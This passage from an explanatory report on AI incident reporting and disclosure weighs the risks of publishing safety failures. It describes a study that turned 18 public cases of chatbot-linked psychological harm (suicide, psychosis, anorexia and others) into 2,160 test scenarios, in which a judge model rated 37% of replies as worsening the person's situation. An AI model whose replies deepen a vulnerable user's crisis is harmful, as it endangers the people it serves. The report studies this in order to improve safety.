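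Disclosure can also help attackers. Staufer and colleagues considered the risk that listing safety gaps would point criminals to weak products, and included only information already public. This risk is a good reason to delay publishing a working attack until the developer has fixed the flaw, but not to withhold a failure rate, which gives an attacker very little information.

### Incident reports

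Incident reports come after someone has been harmed, but they can reveal failures that no tester had imagined. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) turned 18 reported cases of psychological harm involving chatbots into tests. There were three cases each of addiction, anorexia, depression, homicide, psychosis and suicide. The team used GPT-5 to vary the person's age, sex and income and the details of the situation, which produced 2,160 scenarios.

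The team then ran each scenario with four models. Of the replies an LLM judge classified, it labeled 37% as making the person's situation worse. That figure is uncertain because the judge saw each reply without the earlier conversation. A reply that looks harmless alone may be dangerous in context, and vice versa. The method is more valuable than the percentage because it turned a few real cases into thousands of situations to test.

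Archiwaranguprok and colleagues also argue that companies improve safety mostly after harm becomes public. Their examples include suicide prevention features that Character.AI added after a lawsuit. Shared reports could at least let one company learn from another's failure before its own users are harmed.

A report about a flaw in an agent can also warn people who are still running the faulty software, as an advisory about Guan's attacks could have done. An advisory takes little effort to write, but attackers can learn about the flaw from it, and it may embarrass the company.

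Reports about chatbots carry more risk. They can contain very private conversations, and Saltz and Leibowicz list protecting privacy in such reports as an unsolved problem. A company may also fear that its report will become evidence in a lawsuit. The single form that Longpre and colleagues propose would make reports easier to compare, but it would not remove that fear. The 18 cases in the simulation study were already public, and nobody knows how many similar cases exist only in companies' records.
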